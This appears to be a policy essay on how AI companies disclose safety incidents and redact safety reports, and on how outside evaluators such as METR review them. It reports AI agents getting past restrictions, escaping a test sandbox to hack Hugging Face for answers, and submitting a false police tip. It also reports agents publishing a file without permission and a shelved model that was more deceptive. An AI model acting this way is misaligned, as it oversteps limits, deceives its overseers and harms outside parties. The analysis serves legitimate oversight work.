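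Anthropic blamed most of the behaviour on what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation is about the model, but Anthropic's remedies also address the company's own procedures. It is changing Claude's training, and it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also took some evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems.

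Anthropic also built software that blocked all the described cases in the company's own tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better test would use incidents that the software's builders had never seen. An outside assessor could run it and publish only the share of incidents that the software blocked.

### Eighty-one days

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, as part of an automated task. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the form there to send the police a tip, suggesting that it might have seen somebody matching the description. The page contained no description, and Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

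Nothing was in Claude's way in this case, so persistence doesn't explain it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the instructions were at fault at least as much as the model, and a company can admit that its instructions were incomplete without revealing anything dangerous.

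The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notification to October 7, nine days later. Anthropic's own note gives October 8, possibly because one date is for a first call and the other for the meeting that followed. The police therefore waited about 81 days, and for nearly nine-tenths of that time Anthropic did not know about the tip either. A law requiring companies to report within three days of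 discovery would have saved six days, while better monitoring could have saved more than two months.

The State Department had a better reason to complain. The earliest visa application dates from May, and the department heard about it on October 8, at least 130 days later. Its case got less attention because the official who described it did not mention the delay.

The police could establish all of this from a time stamp, a spam folder and a phone call, without understanding how Claude works. Anthropic could not have disputed the main facts.

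### Hugging Face

This run of disclosures began on July 16, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and had put the models in an environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

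That summary describes no method, but it gave a rival enough information to act. Fortune (2026) reports that the incident prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three cases of Claude reaching the open internet. Anthropic published them on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's statement. Anthropic did not need to know how OpenAI's models had escaped, because it was looking for signs that its own models had escaped.

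In August, while gathering records to share with METR for an outside review, Anthropic noticed a set of test runs that its earlier search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, in those runs. It also describes a much wider search, of about 481 million records, that found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, Claude gained access to real systems while its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

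OpenAI may not have had to report anything. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a "critical safety incident" in identical words. The break-in caused none of the harm that three of the four kinds of incident require, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

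The fourth kind has three conditions. The model must use deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the first two are arguable. The models used stolen answers, but the public doesn't know whether they tried to hide it, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and far short of mass injury.

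All three conditions must hold at once. If a lawyer put the chances at 70%, 70% and 30%, and treated them as independent, the chance of a duty to report would be

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.15.

Given those odds, a company could reasonably decide to stay silent. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the test is circular: often only an investigation can establish whether a model deceived its developer, and the report is supposed to start that investigation. They would make companies report whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, including safety failures that have not yet hurt anyone. If a quick report would interfere with repairs, the company could send a short notice first and the full account later.

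Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list about a dozen things they still wanted to know, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. Most of the answers would be safe to publish, including how long the breach went unnoticed, whether OpenAI had seen warning signs before, how quickly it alerted Hugging Face, and when it planned to restart the tests. Two need more care, because a full description of the test environment, or of how OpenAI detected the breach, might help somebody get past similar defences. OpenAI could give those to an outside reviewer and publish the rest.

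Another weakness of voluntary reporting is that the companies that volunteer attract the most criticism. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal approached it. If the newspaper had never heard of the incident, Google would have looked more careful than its competitors.

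In October the White House announced that reporting was no longer voluntary. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. It also did not define an incident, so a company can't be sure whether one false tip in a spam folder counts. If every such tip does, officials may receive more reports than they can read.

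### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour by its models, along with a new framework for investigating and disclosing such cases. In one, an agent worked out an answer with code, then put a file on the public internet without asking the user so that it would have an online source to cite. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags new incidents of ‘concerning’ behavior*, quotes the company's view that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves".

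Twelve days later the public learned that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, and this time there was much less to examine. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal named the kinds of failure, reporting that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

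The announcement was believable despite its brevity, because cancelling a release is expensive. A company that only wanted to look careful could praise its own standards for free, and would be unlikely to give up a month's sales of a finished model. The decision is also good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, which outsiders previously had to take on trust.

They still couldn't tell how bad the model was. If the previous model lied in 1% of tests, "more deceptive" might mean that the new one lied in 2% or in 40%. They also couldn't tell whether the model had become worse or the standard had become stricter. If an earlier model would also have failed the new standard, the people using it have a problem today. OpenAI could have published the old model's score, the new model's score and the limit without describing any test questions. The same three numbers for the later GPT-6.2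 Astra would have shown whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

### Two resignations

Employees usually know about a process failure first, and some speak up when they leave. Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. On May 17, 2024, he explained in a series of posts on X why he had resigned. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published his farewell letter to colleagues on February 9, 2026.

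Leike's most quoted line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Nobody can check that directly, because people will disagree about what counts as a back seat. His statement that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research over the previous few months was more useful, because outsiders could compare it with a public promise. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had promised the team's field of work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Jeremy Kahn made the comparison within days, reporting in Fortune that, according to several people who knew about the team's requests, OpenAI had repeatedly turned them down and had never delivered the 20%.

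Even this promise was hard to hold OpenAI to, because it could be read in two ways. It could mean a fifth of those chips for the whole four years, or a fifth of their total output over four years, almost all of which the company could leave to the last year. Under the second reading, a team that got very little in its first ten months couldn't prove that OpenAI had broken the promise. Leike's posts did not mention the 20%, so readers had to connect them to the promise themselves.

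Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", and many news reports led with those words. He blamed a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. About Anthropic, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people there constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. He named no decision, date or rule. An outsider could check his job and much of the research he listed, including work on why AI models flatter people and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, but that wouldn't show whether Anthropic had done something wrong.

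Sharma may not have meant the letter as a complaint, so it would be unfair to call it a failed one. He was saying goodbye to colleagues and explaining why he wanted to write and perhaps study poetry. But the public read it as a warning, and as a warning it gave only the first level of detail from the lock example. Readers could tell that there was a risk but not where it was, while Leike's posts at least indicated where to look.

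Staff who leave may also have legal reasons to be vague. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, although California's law on frontier AI now protects some employees who report serious dangers.

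### Asking an outsider first

An employee who notices something odd may not know whether it is a scandal or normal practice. Asking a colleague can be risky, and the employee can't take back what they tell a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that began as OAISIS, runs a free service called Third Opinion for people in this position. The employee sends a question through an anonymous online tool, leaving out anything confidential. The initiative helps sharpen the question, agrees with the employee on which independent experts to ask, and passes back their answers.

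Someone at the lock company could ask an expert, "If a firm promises two checks before sale and does the second one a month after, would you consider that serious?" The expert can answer without knowing the firm, the product or the person. The expert might say that everybody does this, which would spare the employee a needless fight, or that the second check finds most faults, which would be a good reason to go to the regulator.

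The experts depend entirely on what the employee tells them. If the second check did happen on time and the employee was looking at the wrong file, they can't discover it. Their answer is therefore advice and can't replace an attestation from somebody who has seen the records.

Leaving out details protects the employee as well as the company. Suppose 400 people know that a company released a model before finishing its tests, 30 know which test was missing, and five know the day a manager approved the release. A complaint with only the first fact could have come from any of the 400. Adding the other two makes it much easier to check, but leaves five suspects. Details of a process failure mostly help the employer find out who complained, whereas details of a dangerous method help an attacker. The employee may therefore do better to publish only the first fact and give the other two to a regulator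 in confidence.

### Five things to ask of a process claim

An informative claim that a safety process failed should name the commitment that the organisation broke. Leike's complaint became useful once somebody compared it with a promise. The police complaint had force because it included dates, and the State Department's count of 20 let readers weigh a claim about unspecified forms. Readers also need to know who knew about the failure, and since when, to tell an oversight from a cover-up. They need to know what has changed because that determines whether the danger has passed and whether it is safe to publish more.

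| Case | Which commitment? | When? | How often? | Who knew? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October report | Instructions to Claude, with a gap where forms were concerned | July 18 for the tip, May and August for the visa forms | One tip; 20 visa applications, counted by the State Department | Anthropic from late September, the agencies about ten days later | Live internet access off for internal tests, new monitoring and training |
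| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The models should have had no internet access | Dates of the two announcements, but not of the detection | One break-in, with earlier warning signs unknown | Unanswered | Unanswered in July |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A company standard, not described | Before a planned October release | Categories without numbers | The head of safety | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Leike's posts | A public promise of computing power, which he did not mention | "Past few months" | "Sometimes" | OpenAI's leaders, with whom he had long disagreed | He left |
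| Sharma's letter | None | Throughout his time there | "Repeatedly" | Nobody named | He left |

Anthropic's case is the strongest, although two of the most useful facts came from the agencies that received the forms. The column on who knew is the weakest overall. Companies are much more willing to describe what their models did than to say which manager had seen a warning, and an employee who names a manager risks a lawsuit. A company could instead give the manager's job title and the date, as in "The head of testing had the report on March 3," which is enough for a board or a regulator to follow up.

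### Judging the danger from a broken rule

A claim can cover all five questions and still give a false idea of how large the danger is. The false tip had a date, a victim and an angry police department, but it went to a spam folder. The White House described Anthropic's cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, while Anthropic stressed their minimal impact. Both descriptions fit the same 20 unprocessed visa applications. A minister who read only the White House's description would probably overestimate the harm. Anthropic's description alone might lead a minister to overlook that a model had filed government forms for months unnoticed.

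Counts can also mislead in both directions. Three incidents in 141,006 test runs is about one in 47,000, while four incidents in 481 million records is about one in 120 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added an enormous number of records from activities in which such an incident was much less likely, not because Claude had become thousands of times safer between July and September. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, so the informative figure would be incidents per run in that partner's tests that had a live connection.

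The number of promises a company breaks also depends on how many it makes. If one company promises 20 safety tests and skips two, while another promises five and completes them all, only the first has broken its word, but it has done 18 tests to the other's five. Critics who count only breaches give companies a reason to promise less, and vague promises like OpenAI's 20% pledge are an easy way to do that.

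In the Hugging Face case, how worrying the models are depends on how well OpenAI built its test environment. If it was badly built, the engineers were careless but the models may have done nothing remarkable. If it was well built, the models overcame a serious barrier, which is a much bigger problem for everyone else. Arnold and Llerena list this among the first questions they want OpenAI to answer. OpenAI could do so by hiring a few experienced security specialists to try to get out of an identical environment, then publishing how many succeeded and how long they took. That human baseline would show whether the problem was careless engineering or capable models, without revealing the way out.

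## Redacted safety reports and the outsiders who read the full text

A company can admit that it skipped a safety test without revealing much about its technology, but explaining why a powerful model is safe to use requires details about what the model can do and how the company trained and guards it. AI companies therefore publish some of their safety reports with passages removed, and a few let outsiders read the full text and comment on it.

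### What California lets a company cut

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets a developer redact the documents it must publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full law, including these rules in section 22757.12(f).

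The listed reasons for redaction include protecting trade secrets but not avoiding embarrassment. A company that wants to keep something from its competitors therefore doesn't need to invent a safety reason.

The duty to describe a redaction applies only to the extent "permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Suppose the lock company removes a paragraph about its lock's wireless link. Mentioning the link would tell a burglar what kind of attack to try. The company could instead write that it removed a paragraph about an unrepaired weakness, to protect public safety. The burglar would then learn much less, and the regulator would still know what to ask about.

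The law sends other information to officials and keeps most of it from the public.

| Document | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency report | Everyone | The company's rules, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, with redactions allowed |
| Internal-use summary | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the risks from models the company uses itself, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
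| Incident report | The same office, within 15 days of discovery | The date, a short plain statement, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use |
| Employee report | The attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person at the company | Information about a serious danger or a breach of the law |
| Annual totals, from 2027 | The legislature and the governor | Anonymised figures on incidents and employee reports |

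Journalists can't get the confidential internal-use, incident and employee reports through a public-records request. The office may show internal-use reports only to staff with a specific need. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to lawmakers, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first seriously consider any risk to trade secrets or security.

The public may learn very little from the annual totals. If the total in the first report is two incidents, readers won't know whether one company had both or how close anyone came to being hurt. A total of zero might be more informative, because it would suggest that the legal definition leaves out incidents as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face.

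The company must store the full text for five years, but the section does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to read it. The attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. An employee who has read both versions could provide that reason. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a suspected breach, such as an unjustified redaction.

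### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach. The state legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, but later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The June version would have let the attorney general read a company's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. This would have made bad redactions much easier to catch, since an official could have compared the published protocol with the fuller text without suing anyone.

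According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's July 2026 law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could test redactions well if it can read the full text and say publicly when a redaction was unjustified. An auditor that can only confirm that the company followed its own procedures may never have to consider whether the public should have seen a redacted passage.

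Companies can choose to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs gives the European AI Office its full safety report on a model, with cuts only where national security law requires them. It publishes a summary of the report only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

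A European official can therefore compare the full report with the public one, which a Californian official usually can't. But the public European version is a summary, with no black bars to show what was left out, so its readers may not notice an omission that Californian readers could see and ask about.

### A pilot report with small cuts

Anthropic tried the process on itself before any of the three American laws took effect. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced an assessment of the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not completely negligible for Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when the work began.

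Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from the public version if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. An internal review team, Anthropic's wider technical staff and METR could all read the removed passages. Anthropic asked the internal team and METR to comment on both the redactions and the report's argument.

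METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the cuts to that report as relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, since readers of a redacted report can't otherwise know that the unmarked parts are complete.

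METR also considered whether the stated reasons for the redactions were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. It thought the redactions were justified on balance. It expected that publishing each passage would have either done little for transparency or safety or caused harm.

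Part of METR's conclusion depended on hidden material. To judge how far Opus 4 had advanced on an earlier model, METR used Anthropic's estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. It used other private details to agree that the finding for Opus 4 also applied to its successor, Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentioned that Anthropic had shared this information, but did not reveal it. Because METR could not directly verify the compute estimates, it had to trust Anthropic on them, and the public had to trust METR in turn.

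METR's questions may have been more useful than its access to the redacted passages. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including one about a kind of training pressure that could have made some of the evidence less reliable. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who had only compared the redacted and unredacted versions could easily have missed this problem.

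An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR wanted to check Anthropic's private answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview when it published the review. Anthropic read the review before publication because of a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes.

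### From five passages to most of the evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic gave almost the same two reasons for redacting parts of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again read the full text and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was useful to outsiders because they could check it without seeing anything confidential.

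The contents page of Anthropic's broader Risk Report from the same month lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can see that an appendix was withheld but not what it was about. It sits between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it also concerns security, Anthropic may have a good reason to hide even its title.

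That report also had a section on the risk that AI might take over the work of AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that METR had read and the public had not. Although METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, it publicly concluded in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

The next Risk Report appeared in August 2026 and was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The public file has "Redacted" in its name. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was grateful that Anthropic had published a good deal of alarming information it did not have to, but assumed that the company had not silently left out the worst. thezvi also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's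 board, could have asked for an outside review and had not.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR used a private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A note at the top of the review said that Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, and that the review described every redaction important to its conclusions.

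*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

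Suppose the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, a number invented for this example. If the errors are as likely to be high as low, the chance that the true factor is above two is

P(Z > (2 − 1.97) / 0.3) = P(Z > 0.1) ≈ 46%,

where Z is a standard normal variable. Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high would lower this somewhat, but a reader of the public sentence might have put the chance close to zero. Rounding usually costs a reader little. It cost a lot here because the estimate was so close to the number in the sentence.

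The franker wording describes no method and adds only slightly to what the public sentence revealed about Anthropic's pace, so it is hard to see what a rival could have done with it. The public had to wait 83 days for METR's correction. To its credit, Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to remove the 1.97 from METR's review.

Anthropic cut much more from a second METR document published that day. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

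METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden, the difficulty that California's exception allows for. METR also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but other outside experts could not examine it.

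### Evaluators inside the company

METR's right to tell readers about cuts was fairly new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with several companies, in which a company could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned such changes only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies firmly to account.

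In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside one company might carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

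Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who get company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. Three weeks later, Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence on AI research, which substantially limited what readers could check, even if the cuts may have been narrow in subject.

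Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says Anthropic admits that it approves new evaluators' reports. Readers who see that "an independent evaluator" found a model safe therefore need to know which evaluator it was and whether the company could have stopped the report.

Financial independence is another difficulty. Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. But in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. It also acknowledged there that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody had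 settled how to fund them.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four makes it less likely that one friendly reviewer will determine how the public sees the company. But if their scopes are separate, they may all miss a problem that falls between them.

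Delaying a safety report can do as much damage as redacting it, and readers are less likely to notice. If an assessor finds a fault in May and publishes in August, the report may look complete even though people used the faulty model all summer. The assessor could show the delay by printing the date it finished its work and the date it first asked to publish, which would reveal nothing about OpenAI's technology. The assessor's right to publish independently helps readers most if it also allows the assessor to publish those two dates and say that OpenAI made redactions.

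### Sharing with competitors in private

AI companies can also warn one another directly. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. If one company discovers an attack that works on several companies' models, sharing it under the agreement is sensible because the others can repair their models before the public hears of it.

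The agreement does little for people outside the Forum. A developer that isn't a member may have the same weakness and never hear about it. The public can't tell whether a company passed on a warning or whether the others acted on it. A member also has a reason to hold back whatever would help its rivals most, which may include the best evidence of how dangerous its new model is.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that competitors have tried sharing details privately, but that doing so is very difficult, both socially and legally. Researchers at AI companies often learn how others handle safety from public papers, system cards and risk reports instead, though these rarely give enough detail to copy. The events of July fit this account, since OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs.

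Cotra, who works at METR, therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could check its judgement and tell a careful evaluator from one that was merely friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that redactions will prevent evaluators from doing this perfectly. METR's assessment of November 5, six weeks later, fell well short of that goal because METR didn't control the evidence.

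### When a safety reason covers a commercial one

The main objection to redacted reports is that a company can claim to protect public safety when it is really protecting its profits or reputation. Sometimes the motives can't be separated. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

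Anthropic's reason for the November cuts was to keep research methods from other developers. That helps Anthropic stay ahead, and it may also make everyone safer if faster competition would leave less time to prepare for more powerful AI. Even the people who made the cuts may not know which benefit mattered more to them.

An outside reader could test for bias without knowing anyone's motives, by counting how many of the missing passages would have made the public more worried and how many less. Suppose an ordinary trade secret is equally likely to do either. Then the chance that all five passages missing from a report would be worrying ones is

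(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

A reviewer who found that five out of five redacted passages were worrying could reasonably ask the company for an explanation, and could publish the count without revealing the passages. The count wouldn't prove bad faith, because nearly any detail about some subjects, such as AI speeding up AI research, might alarm somebody.

Labels work well against silent deletion, because a company that must mark every gap would have to break the rule to hide a bad result by leaving out the page. They are less useful against careful wording. "Not yet by a factor of 2" reads as complete, so a reader has no reason to suspect that a franker version exists. The company also writes its own labels, so it can withhold an embarrassing page as "trade secrets" as long as the page contains one real secret.

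If a page contained both a training method and a bad test result, for example, a better rule would let the company remove the method but make it leave the result. If the company said it couldn't separate them, it could give the full page to an outsider who would publish an attestation, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for test results.

Keeping the full text for five years should discourage some dishonest redactions, because somebody may eventually read it. The fine alone won't deter companies much. SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, and Reuters reports that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. If an embarrassing passage would take 0.1% off a trillion-dollar valuation, hiding it saves shareholders $1 billion, a thousand times the largest fine for one violation. A lawsuit that could make the passage public would be a stronger deterrent.

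Few commercial secrets in AI are likely to need five years of secrecy. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months. A law could require a company to publish each redacted passage after two years or explain again why it can't, much as Keim proposed for the botulinum data. The company would keep its head start, and readers could find out whether its original reasons for the redaction were honest.

Outside readers can catch things that labels and archives don't reveal, but the companies choose these readers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.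 Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would have to step aside if the rules for financial auditors applied.

METR's record is better than one would expect from this criticism. It has publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, corrected the impression left by "less than two", and told readers that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company could easily have avoided all three. But none of these findings stopped a release or cost Anthropic much money, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work if one did.

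Gyges is right that the access depends on Anthropic's consent. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A company that can choose its readers may prefer those it finds easier to work with, even if it never asks anyone to change what they write.

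A second reader whom the company did not choose would help. Suppose METR and an auditor appointed by a regulator each have a 30% chance of overlooking an unjustified redaction. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 9% of the time. If they share friends, funders and assumptions, the figure could be almost 30%, little better than METR alone. The audits Illinois will require from 2028 could supply such a reader, but much of the benefit may disappear if companies can pick their own auditors.
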